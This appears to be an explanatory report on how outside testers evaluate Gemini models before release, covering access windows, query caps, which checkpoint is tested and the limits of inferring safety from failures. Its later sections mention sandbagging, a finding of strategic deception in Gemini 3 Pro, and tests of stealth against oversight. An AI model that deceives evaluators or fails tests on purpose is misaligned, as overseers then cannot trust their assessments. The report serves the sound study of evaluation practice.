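# The conditions under which outside testers evaluated Gemini models before release

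## What outside testing of Gemini is and where its terms are recorded

Gemini is the family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has released since 2023. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the Gemini 3 series "natively multimodal reasoning models", meaning that a single model handles text, images, audio and video, and works through a problem in steps before it answers. People use Gemini in Google's products, and developers send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API).

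Google tests its new models itself. For the strongest ones, it also brings in outside testers, which are companies, research groups or government institutes that test a model at Google's invitation or by agreement. According to the first Gemini technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google began working with "a small set of independent external groups" in 2023. A later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains that Google's External Safety Testing Program generally focuses on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, so a smaller or lightly updated Gemini may not have gone through it.

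Some testers run structured evaluations, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others explore the model by hand or try to provoke harmful behavior (red teaming). Testers have examined cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. They may study capability, meaning what the model can do, or propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted.

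What testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Google describes this access in both technical reports as black-box, meaning that testers send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internal activity or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Two safeguards can also keep testers from seeing the model's full abilities. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A safety filter is a separate system that blocks harmful inputs or outputs while the model runs, and Google can switch it off without changing the model. Switching off the filters does not remove refusal training, so a tester who wants to measure capability alone would ideally have a helpful-only model, a version that never had that training.

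### From checkpoint to general release

A Gemini model gets most of its abilities from initial training on a very large body of data, and further training shapes how it uses them. Throughout this process, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for severe risks, treats two checkpoints as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. By that definition, a statement that outsiders tested a given Gemini model can be accurate even if they tested a different checkpoint from the one the public got.

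Release also comes in stages, which took two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced the model as "rolling out soon" on 30 September 2026, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that its first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Subscribers to the AI Ultra plan were to follow once Google considered the model robust enough, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). General release came on 13 October, with a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

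Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro more slowly, in stages. Google's model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, distinguishes an experimental version (03-25) from a preview version (05-06). A generally available (GA) version followed. The outside testers in Google's program worked on the 05-06 preview. In this case, testing "before release" meant before general availability, though the public had already had an earlier version since March.

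Under the framework, Google undertakes to assess a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first "external deployment", which means any release to people outside the company. A footnote allows an exception for low-risk deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible body inside Google finds the remaining risk acceptable. Giving an outside safety tester access seems to fit Google's definition of such a deployment (a small, private release to particular groups), although Google does not say so explicitly. If it does fit, outside testers can start before Google has finished its own assessment. This would be useful because Google could still act on their findings, but the model may keep changing after they finish.

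### What the Frontier Safety Framework commits Google to

Google first published the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, reaching version 3.1 in April 2026. It centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. The CCLs cover CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. For instance, a model reaches the CBRN level when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

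Google runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to these levels. It sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL so that it can tell when a model is approaching one. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattack but reached no CCL, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google adds that the outside testers' findings on that model "informed the CCL determination".

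Google largely decides whether outsiders take part at all. One of the framework's four core components is to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", wording that Google DeepMind repeats on its public page about the framework. Google also writes that it "may engage" outside actors, including governments, and that it reviews outside evaluations "as appropriate". The word "required" leaves room for duties set outside the framework, such as those in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers. The framework sets no minimum access window (the period during which a tester can use the model before release), does not specify which checkpoint testers receive or whether the filters are on, and gives testers no right to publish. The terms of a particular test therefore have to come from records of that test.

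### The records and how much weight they bear

Most of those records come from Google, and its technical reports are the most informative about terms. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens these reports to academic papers. The reports on Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 each have a passage on outside testing that covers the checkpoint, the type of access and, roughly, the duration. These passages are good evidence of what Google did, especially where it had little to gain from the disclosure, as when it wrote that its outside groups did not test the final 2.5 Pro. They are weaker evidence of what the testers found, because Google reports the findings in its own words.

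Model cards are much shorter. Google describes them as holding "essential information" about a model and says it may update them, so the date of a card matters. For example, Google renamed the version of 2.5 Pro it had first called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for a later one. Anyone who relied on the wrong edition of the 2.5 Pro card would attribute a test result to the wrong model. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, shows one date per card, usually that of the latest update.

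Google has also issued safety reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, which set out the severe-risk assessment that the card summarizes. They give outside findings for each risk, though the entries can be brief. On chemical and biological risks, Google writes in the Gemini 3 Pro report that "the third party evaluator(s)" ran a scenario-based red-teaming exercise. They found that the model might save time for technically trained users and had minimal, sometimes negative, value for people with less training. On radiological and nuclear risks, the evaluators rated the potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels. In these passages, Google does not give the number of scenarios or the hours spent, or make clear whether there was more than one evaluator.

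Some of the practical terms are clearest in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute asked developers about their outside testing and published a summary of the replies. Google's entry covers the length of access, the state of the filters, limits on the number of queries, the logging of testers' prompts, and pay. It is more specific than the technical report on several of these points, and Google did not choose the questions. But the entry is still Google's own account, and it covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute cites the survey and the technical report together for the whole entry, so a reader cannot always tell which one supports a given statement.

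Confirmation has to come from the testers' own publications, but some of these are not detailed enough to provide it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. It summarizes trends across those systems, so readers cannot use it to determine the testing window, model version or safeguards for a single Gemini test.

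Each detail of the testing falls into one of three groups: Google has stated it, a tester has confirmed it, or nobody has disclosed it. Google's statements may well be true, and Google is best placed to know its own procedures. But a Google statement repeated in a technical report, a survey answer and a press article still counts as one source.

### Who the testers are

Google has named its outside testers late and only in part. The Gemini 2.5 report describes them only as "civil society and commercial organizations". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported a company statement, made during a dispute over the model's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5.

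Google again withheld the testers' names in the Gemini 3 Pro report, saying only that it chooses them for their knowledge of the field and their experience in evaluating models. It did name Panoplia Laboratories, but for a separate exercise, a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, coordinated and partly funded the trial, and the Gemini model in it was 2.5 Pro. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, saw no reason to keep the testing institutions anonymous and hoped they were reputable. His complaint is fair, because without a name a reader can't look up a tester's earlier work or ask the tester whether Google's summary is right.

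Within a month, Google DeepMind named some of the testers. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write for the company that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" help to test its models, including Gemini 3. Apollo Research has also tested other companies' models for covert and deceptive behavior. Isaac and Larter do not say who ran which test, so it remains unknown who ran, for example, the chemical and biological exercise. They write that Google has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test "our most capable models", and they announce a broader research partnership that includes shared access to models and data. They do not specify which Gemini versions the institute tested, or at what point before or after release.

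*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a pilot with four more organizations: the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The partners put confidential test questions to a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. The pilot concerns a way of keeping test questions secret. The paper does not present it as a safety test of a leading model before release, so it is not a basis for listing the four partners as having done such testing.

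Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October 2026, covers the newest generation. It has a wider scope than the Gemini 3 Pro report, with sections on safeguards, monitoring after launch and the Fairwind Program. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security in a separate post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the day of general release. The report's contents page lists "Independent External Safety Testing" on page 19 and "Working with Other Third Parties" on page 20, as well as separate entries on outside testing under CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. These headings show where Google discusses outside testing, but not who tested Argon, for how long or on what terms.

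### What to ask of any such test

A published result from an outside test of Gemini means little until a reader has answers, or knows that there are none, to these questions:

- How long did the testers have, and how much could they run in that time? Failure to find a problem in a few days of limited queries is weak evidence that the problem is absent.
- Which version did they test, and what changed between it and the version on release?
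- Which safeguards were on? If a filter blocked the request, the result is evidence about the filter and leaves open what the model could have done.
- Who received the findings, and did they arrive in time to affect the release?
- Who published them, and in whose words?
- Who chose the testers, and who paid them?

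## Checking how long testers had and how much they could run

How much evidence outside testers can gather depends on how long they have access to a model and how many requests they can send in that time. Google has given the length of access for some Gemini models as a range of weeks, but it has described its request quotas without giving numbers.

### Access windows from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 4

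According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, outside groups had access to a February 2024 checkpoint of 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The report doesn't specify how many. According to the same passage, some groups worked on the tests full-time, while others spent one to three days a week on them.

Google was more specific about Gemini 2.5 Pro in its answers to the survey described earlier. The Future of Life Institute asked each company to choose, from a set of ranges, the longest period in which any outside evaluator had continuous access before release. Google chose more than three weeks and at most five.

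The newer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, reports that testers had more than two weeks and at most three with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its survey form still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's model, but Google labeled several of its answers as applying to 3.1 Pro, and the institute's grading sheet lists the testing window under that model. The new figure is therefore an addition to the earlier one, not a correction.

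Together, the two answers mean that the longest window became shorter between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, by anywhere from about a day to almost three weeks. Google also told the institute that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship model under the Frontier Safety Framework. It may have seen 3.1 Pro as an update that needed less outside testing, but it gave no reason in its answer about the window.

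Google's testing window for 2.5 Pro was longer than OpenAI's for GPT-5, and its window for 3.1 Pro falls in the same range as OpenAI's for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for both models, GPT-5 in the earlier edition and GPT-5.5 in the later one. In the earlier edition, xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name its testers.

Neither survey covers Gemini 3 Pro. The institute's grading sheet for 3.1 Pro includes other testing details from Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, but it gives no access window for Gemini 3 Pro itself. The 3.1 Pro figure can't stand in for the missing one, because Google treats the two releases differently. The survey also covers only each company's most capable public model, so it leaves out the smaller Gemini 3 models.

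Gemini 4 Argon came out after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. For that model, readers can check the sections on outside testing in Google's own safety report. The 13 days between Argon's announcement and its general release don't show how long safety testers had, since they may have started well before the announcement or finished before it.

### Why the longest window is not the typical one

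The survey question covers only the longest time that any tester had. If one tester examined a model for 20 days and two others for three days each, the company would correctly answer "more than two weeks", and a reader could easily assume that all three had about that long. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as part of a "diverse group" of outside experts who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave one range for all of them. The answer doesn't show which tester had the longest window or which risk that tester studied, so a reader can't assume, for instance, that the cyberattack tests lasted more than two weeks.

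Groups with the same length of access can also do different amounts of testing. In a three-week window, a group that tests full-time puts in 15 working days, while a group that tests one day a week, as some did with Gemini 1.5 Pro, puts in three. The institute's earlier entry on 2.5 Pro likewise mentions "varying time commitments" among the testers.

The maximum can also understate a tester's time, because the question covers only continuous access. A tester with two separate ten-day periods of access would count as having had ten days. This is less of a concern than the overstatement, since a single short window is probably more common, but the survey does not establish that.

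A range such as "two to three weeks" is therefore best read as an upper limit on one tester's unbroken access. To judge a finding, a reader needs to know how many working days the tester spent on it. Google has not given this number in its survey answers for either model.

### Early access for the US government

Government testers in the United States may get access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, under a "voluntary framework" that an executive order called for in June 2026. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), in the law and national security publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

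Thirty days would be longer than the longest window for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so giving an agency a model three days before release would also comply. The actual practice is hard to check because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

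Google said in September that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The article does not report how long the access would last. It mentions that Washington had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models, but does not report that Google's offer was part of it. The timing and the word "voluntarily" make that plausible but do not confirm it.

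Argon was released in stages, so "before release" could mean before the selected cyber defenders got the model or before the public did. If the government had access by the day of the announcement, it had at least 13 days before the general release, but perhaps no time before the defenders got the model. Officials with early access might have run a full set of evaluations, or only looked at the model briefly without testing it.

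### Query quotas and agent tasks

A long testing window helps little if a tester can send only a few requests a day. In the survey on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google chose the answer "elevated but capped", meaning that testers had higher quotas than the public or business customers but still had explicit limits. Examples of such limits in the survey are requests per minute and tokens per day. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes.) OpenAI and Meta chose the same answer.

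Google added that it sets the rate for each testing partner according to the partner's needs and the kind of evaluation. It provided higher quotas "where required", though the rate "often depended on technical feasibility". This does not make clear whether every tester had more than the public quota. The wording also suggests that some testers may have received less than they asked for because Google lacked the capacity to serve an unreleased model at that rate. Google gave much the same answer for 2.5 Pro.

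Whether a cap matters depends on the kind of test. In a single-prompt test, the tester sends one question and scores one answer. In an agent task, the model works toward a goal over many steps, for example by running a command on a computer and using the output to choose what to try next. Software called a scaffold carries out the commands and returns the results. Each step is a new request, and a simple scaffold resends the whole record of earlier steps each time.

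Token use therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. In a hypothetical run of 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 5.05 million. Under an imaginary cap of 100 million tokens a day, a tester could send 100,000 single prompts of 1,000 tokens each, or complete 19 of these agent runs. A better scaffold can shorten the record, and a developer may count repeated text differently, so a real run could use much less of the cap.

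Agent runs also take longer, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A tester can save time by starting several runs at once, but a limit on requests per minute also restricts this. Some of the tasks are long, too. Google's own assessments use RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. After the runs, someone has to read at least some of the records to check whether a failure came from the model or from a broken test environment.

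### What a series of failures can show

The numbers in this example are hypothetical and do not describe any actual test of Gemini. A tester has 12 agent tasks and can complete 20 runs a day. A three-week window has at most 15 working days, which allows 300 runs, or 25 on each task. If every run fails, how often might the model still succeed at one of these tasks?

Let *p* be the model's true success rate on the task. The chance that one run fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual method is to find the success rate at which such an unbroken series of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

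(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 25, *p* is about 0.11, so the tester can rule out success rates above about 11% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of working days, assuming 20 runs a day and 12 tasks throughout.

| Working days | How a tester might come to have them | Runs per task | Highest success rate not ruled out |
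|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One day a week for three weeks | 5 | 45% |
| 9 | Three days a week for three weeks | 15 | 18% |
| 15 | Full-time for three weeks | 25 | 11% |
| 25 | Full-time for five weeks | about 42 | 7% |

The increase from 15 to 25 days matches the difference between the most generous readings of Google's answers for 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Pro. That increase matters less than whether the tester works full-time or one day a week.

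A success rate of 11% is high enough to matter when the person misusing the model can try again. Someone who ran the task 20 times would have about a 91% chance of at least one success. The tester's 25 failures would therefore give little assurance about a task such as breaking into a computer network, where one success may be enough.

Pooling all 300 runs gives a limit of about 1% on the average success rate across the 12 tasks, but the success rate on a single dangerous task could be much higher. If the model succeeded 11% of the time at one task and never at the other 11, its average would still be below 1%.

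To get the limit down to 1% on every task, the tester would need 299 runs per task, or about 3,600 in all. This would take about 180 working days at 20 runs a day, or 15 with a quota and equipment that allowed 240 runs a day. The limit depends on the number of runs, so a generous quota can make up for a short window. If a developer discloses the window but not the quota, readers can't calculate how many runs the tester could have done.

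The number of attempts in the example is realistic. In their own evaluations, OpenAI ran each of a set of hacking challenges 16 times with GPT-5.5, and Meta reported results for its Muse Spark model with up to 30 attempts per challenge, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Single-prompt tests can be far larger. One test of Gemini 3 Pro used 75,000 prompts. If none of the prompts in a test that size produced the harmful behavior, the same formula would give a limit of about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. At that rate, a million similar requests from the public could still produce about 40 harmful answers, but such a result would seem to be much stronger evidence than 25 agent runs.

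How much stronger depends on the formula's assumptions, one of which is that the trials are independent. Testers often produce large sets of prompts by rewording a smaller number of basic requests, and a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse most of the rewordings too. Suppose the 75,000 prompts were variations on 50 requests, and all the variations on a request always gave the same result. The test would then contain only 50 independent trials, and the limit would rise from 0.004% to about 6%. Agent runs can have the same problem, for example when a missing program in the test environment makes all 25 attempts fail.

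The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble real misuse. People who want harmful help look for wording that works, share it and reuse it, so their success rate can be far above the average over a tester's prompts. Running more prompts of the same kind does not fix this, even with a large quota. It helps to give skilled people time to search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

### Weak elicitation and real inability

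Even a perfect statistical result applies only to the setup the tester used, because the same model can perform very differently in another setup. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's abilities, and the institute's list of techniques for it includes better prompts, tools, scaffolds, further training and more computing time for each answer. For example, a model might succeed 2% of the time with a basic scaffold and 30% of the time with a better one, so a tester who sees only failures with the basic scaffold has no direct evidence of how the model would perform with the better one.

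Eliciting a model's best performance takes work. For its cyberattack evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, Google built a controller that made the model think in several stages and gave it tools for running commands on Linux and Windows. It tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computing time. An outside tester has to build or adapt comparable tools during the access window, usually for a model it has not used before. In the hypothetical example, a tester who spent the first 5 of 15 days on this would have 10 days left for scored runs, and the limit per task would rise from 11% to about 16%. Without the preparation, the limit would stay at 11%, but the test would be worse because it might not elicit the model's best performance.

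A model may also fail on purpose (called "sandbagging"). Google used automated checks for sandbagging in its own evaluations of 3.1 Pro, and in some areas its staff read the records for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Outside testers also need time for such checks, and if they have little, they may be tempted to count failures without investigating them. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators resources that include time.

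There is a reasonable case for short testing windows. A tester that has run the same tasks on earlier models already has its scaffolds and scoring ready, and may get good results within days. Longer testing either delays the release or has to start on an earlier checkpoint. A short window makes failures hard to interpret, but it doesn't weaken a positive finding. If a tester gets a model to complete a dangerous task in two days, and the result holds up on inspection, the model can do that task.

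Some details in a tester's account help show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the tester elicited it poorly. If the success rate on easier tasks was still rising when access ended, the tester had probably not reached the model's limit. If an older model with known abilities did as well as expected on the same scaffold, the scaffold probably works. It also helps to know whether a human expert could finish the tasks with the same tools. Without such details, a result like "the model failed every task" mostly shows what one team could get the model to do in the time available.

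## Checking which version of Gemini was tested

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the tested version can differ from the one people later use. Google has named or dated the tested version for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro, it has disclosed only that the tested version was an earlier one, similar to the final version.

### The version tested in each generation

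Outside groups tested a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro through the API. To judge how closely that checkpoint matched the released model, a reader would also need to know what training followed.

The outside testers evaluated Preview 05-06 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, before the model was generally available. Google planned to publish its technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). That report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated 17 June, so if Google kept to its plan, general availability came within about six weeks of the preview. The longest testing window, three to five weeks, would fit into that period, so some or all of the testing may have taken place while the public was already using the same preview. Critics disputed whether a preview counts as a release.

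The outside testers had a newer version than the one Google had used by then for most of its own severe-risk tests. In the May card, Google gives full results only for the March version (03-25). It repeated some of its cyberattack tests on Preview 05-06, and for the other risks it inferred from the March results that the preview was unlikely to reach a CCL.

Google writes in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report that outsiders tested "a similar earlier version". It does not name or date that checkpoint in the report, or describe the training that came afterwards.

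Google told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model's card doesn't mention outside testing, so it doesn't identify which version they tested. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) doesn't mention outside testing either, so it doesn't show whether outsiders tested that model.

Readers can look for the tested version of Gemini 4 Argon in the sections on outside testing in Google's safety report.

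Two more Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, followed within weeks. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon's release on 18 November. Five days later, Google DeepMind's index listed a model card for Argon but none for Carbon or Neon. Google may have had both models tested and may have documented this elsewhere, but a reader could not use the index to find which version was tested.

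### The argument from the earlier version to the final one

Google deals with the gap for Gemini 3 Pro by arguing that the two versions were alike. If *E* is the earlier version and *F* the final one, the argument runs as follows:

1. Outside testers found something about *E*.
2. Google's own capability evaluations found no material change from *E* to *F*.
3. So the finding also holds for *F*.

Outsiders have to take the second step on trust because it rests on evidence from inside Google. The company describes the evaluations in general terms, as covering areas such as reasoning, coding, languages, efficiency and "model behavior". It does not publish side-by-side scores for *E* and *F*, define "material", or report that any outside tester checked the comparison. Google did have a reason to take care, because it also ran its own full set of CBRN evaluations on an earlier version and relied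 on the same step to apply them to the final model.

The coarser a comparison of this kind is, the more it can miss. Two models with the same average score can differ clearly on a single ability, as Carbon and Neon do, although they are separate models and not two checkpoints of one. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that they match on an overall index of ability at the "high" effort setting. At that same setting, Neon scores 33.4% and Carbon 28.4% on GDP.pdf, a visual reasoning test. A five-point gain on a visual test is harmless, but a similar gain in troubleshooting virus experiments, for example, might matter a great deal, and an average over general benchmarks could easily hide it.

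Findings about propensity have a more basic problem. Even if *F* can do exactly what *E* could do, it may be more likely or less likely to do it, because training late in development is largely meant to change a model's behavior, such as how often it refuses and how closely it follows instructions.

The two early versions of 2.5 Pro show such a change. Google describes their performance as similar across a range of capabilities, with a significant improvement in code. Yet on an automated test of following instructions while remaining safe, the March version scored 4.3 points above the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May version 10.9 points above it. Safety violations in several languages rose slightly, from 2.14 points below the older model's in March to 1.87 points below in May. Google gives no margins of error, so the rise in violations may be noise, but the 6.6-point gain within six weeks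 on the instruction-following test looks too large to dismiss.

Two of the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro measured propensity. The 75,000-prompt test covered extremism and harm to democracy, and the other found a tendency toward strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's second step gives little reason to think either result applies to the final model. Google's use of the words "model behavior" suggests that it looked at some tendencies, but it doesn't specify which, and its conclusion is about capability. Google also calls the outside results a "helpful baseline" for anticipating how safety will improve as it adds protections, so it expected the model or the system around it to behave differently after the test.

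So the argument works better for some findings than for others:

- If testers got *E* to complete a dangerous task, *F* can probably complete it too, since further training seldom removes an ability altogether. *F* may refuse more often, but a refusal does not show that the ability has gone.
- If testers failed to get *E* to complete the task, everything depends on the second step. A small improvement might be enough for *F* to succeed.
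- If testers measured how often *E* deceived users or gave harmful answers, the figure for *F* could be higher or lower, and only a new test can settle it.

Google should also want the argument to fail when it has used a tester's finding to fix a problem in *E*, because the finding should then no longer hold for *F*. Such a fix makes the test more useful to Google but a worse description of the released model.

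### What Google tested on the final Gemini 3 Pro

Google has good reasons to give outside testers an unfinished version. If they could start only once the model was final, Google would have to delay its release for weeks or release it without their results.

xAI reports in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it also gave outside evaluators an early version of the checkpoint. Anthropic ran the final rounds of its safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This shows that testing the released version is feasible, at least for a developer's own staff, but not that outsiders had that version.

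Google compared general benchmarks and also ran several of its severe-risk evaluations on the final Gemini 3 Pro, as the table shows.

| Risk | Tested on the final version | Tested on an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry; limited extra tests | Google's full set of evaluations; outside tests |
| Cyberattack | Google's 12 hard challenges from its first set | Outside tests |
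| Harmful manipulation | Google's study of whether the model changes people's beliefs and behavior | Outside tests |
| AI research | Google's runs of RE-Bench | Outside tests of sabotage |
| Misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | None that Google identifies | Google's stealth and situational awareness tests; outside tests of deception |

The outside findings on cyberattacks have the best support. The testers found that the earlier version did better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and Google judged this consistent with its own results. Google then tested the final version directly, and it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google judged that the model was still below the CCL partly because it solved none of 13 newer, harder challenges from start to finish. Google does not specify which version it tested on those 13.

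Google ran the extra CBRN tests as a precaution, to look for changes that would call for a full re-evaluation. It did not find enough evidence of such changes. Running these tests was better than relying on general benchmarks alone, because they were aimed at CBRN risks. Google does not report how many tests it ran or what they consisted of, so it is hard to judge how large a change they could have detected.

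The support is weakest for misalignment. Google tested stealth (getting around basic oversight) and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use details of its own setting) only on an earlier version, and wrote that it "expected performance to be similar" in the final one. This was reasonable, but such abilities can change quickly. Three months later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, built on Gemini 3 Pro. Google reports that the newer model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth results were similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, and its strongest measured effect on people's beliefs was the same.

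The comparison shows that one safety-relevant ability can rise sharply while others stay flat, a change that a general comparison might miss. It is not evidence that awareness rose between *E* and *F*, because Google tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, with extra computing time, and the two models compared were probably further apart than *E* and *F* were.

### When Google reassesses a later version

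The same question comes up after release, each time Google updates a model. Once Google has fully assessed a new model under the Frontier Safety Framework, it reassesses later versions only under certain conditions. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the condition was that the later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The framework's April 2026 edition also requires Google to believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A large improvement therefore no longer leads to a full reassessment if Google thinks its earlier reasoning still stands.

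To apply the rule, Google compares new checkpoints with the last one it fully assessed. It looks at the new checkpoint's origin, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run shortened versions of its early warning evaluations. Using the last fully assessed checkpoint for comparison, and not just the immediate predecessor, is sensible because a series of small gains adds up and can eventually trigger a reassessment.

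The reasoning also relies on the safety buffer that the alert thresholds provide. If a model stays below them, models developed before the next regular round of tests should not reach the CCL. This assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. The buffer no longer applies once a model has crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini models had for cyberattack, and Google then has to test again.

Google applied the rule to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. It had built the model on Gemini 3 Flash but compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time. It found that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance that bear on severe risks, so the first condition was not met. Google relied on the results for 3.1 Pro and concluded that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL. It also ran additional tests for cyberattack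 and found the model to be below that CCL.

This seems a fair use of the rule, particularly because Google retested where the buffer had run out. But the card contains no scores for the comparison on severe risks, so readers can't tell how close the two models were.

The rule's conditions concern capability, so a version that is more inclined to deceive but no more capable would not trigger a reassessment. The rule also covers only Google's own assessments, so even when a later version triggers one, the rule does not require outside testers to repeat their tests.

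Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash refers to the card for 3.1 Pro for details of the assessment, and that card refers to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The outside tests in that report covered an unnamed earlier version of 3 Pro. To apply their findings to 3.5 Flash, a reader would have to assume that nothing relevant changed between the earlier and final versions of 3 Pro, between 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, or between 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Google's own figures show that situational awareness did change between 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

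This matters more now that Google is releasing models faster. Artificial Analysis noted that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, which means about 16 days between releases. The longest testing window for 3.1 Pro was two to three weeks. If every new model got a window that long, outside testers would often have to start on one model before Google had released the previous one. Google may well rely more on comparisons with earlier models.

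### What "before release" means for Gemini 4 Argon

For Gemini 4 Argon, "tested before release" can mean before 30 September 2026, when Google began giving the model to selected cyber defenders, or before the general release on 13 October. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the defenders got the model without its cyber guardrails.

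An outside test that ended before 30 September came before both stages, so Google could still have responded to the findings by changing the model or delaying its release to everyone. A test that ended on 8 October, for example, also came before general release, and Google could still have changed what the public got. But the defenders had already been using the model for a week, with fewer restrictions than the public would have. Both tests could be described as "before release", so a reader needs the dates to tell them apart.

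The defenders' work with Argon does not replace a safety test. They may well have noticed and reported problems, but their task was to find and fix software flaws, which gave them no particular reason to check whether the model deceives its users or helps with biological weapons.

The dates also don't show whether the defenders and the public had the same checkpoint. Google used the name Argon at both stages. If it changed only the safety filters in between, the model stayed the same, and a finding about its abilities would apply to both groups. If it added refusal training, the public got a new checkpoint, and the argument from *E* to *F* would be needed again within a single release.

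### What a developer could disclose

A few lines of text would remove much of this uncertainty. The most useful addition would be identifiers for the tested and released checkpoints. Naming an unreleased checkpoint would reveal very little to competitors. Google has already done something similar in the May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro, which gives the exact API names of the March and May versions and lists their benchmark scores side by side.

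The identifiers should come with the dates when the developer saved each checkpoint and when the outside test began and ended. A short description of the training between checkpoints would also help. A reader could then tell a few days of minor corrections from a month of new training on agent tasks.

The record should also include the effort setting. On the visual reasoning test mentioned above, Neon scored 33.4% at the "high" setting but only 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting. That gap was about as large as the gap between two different models at the same setting.

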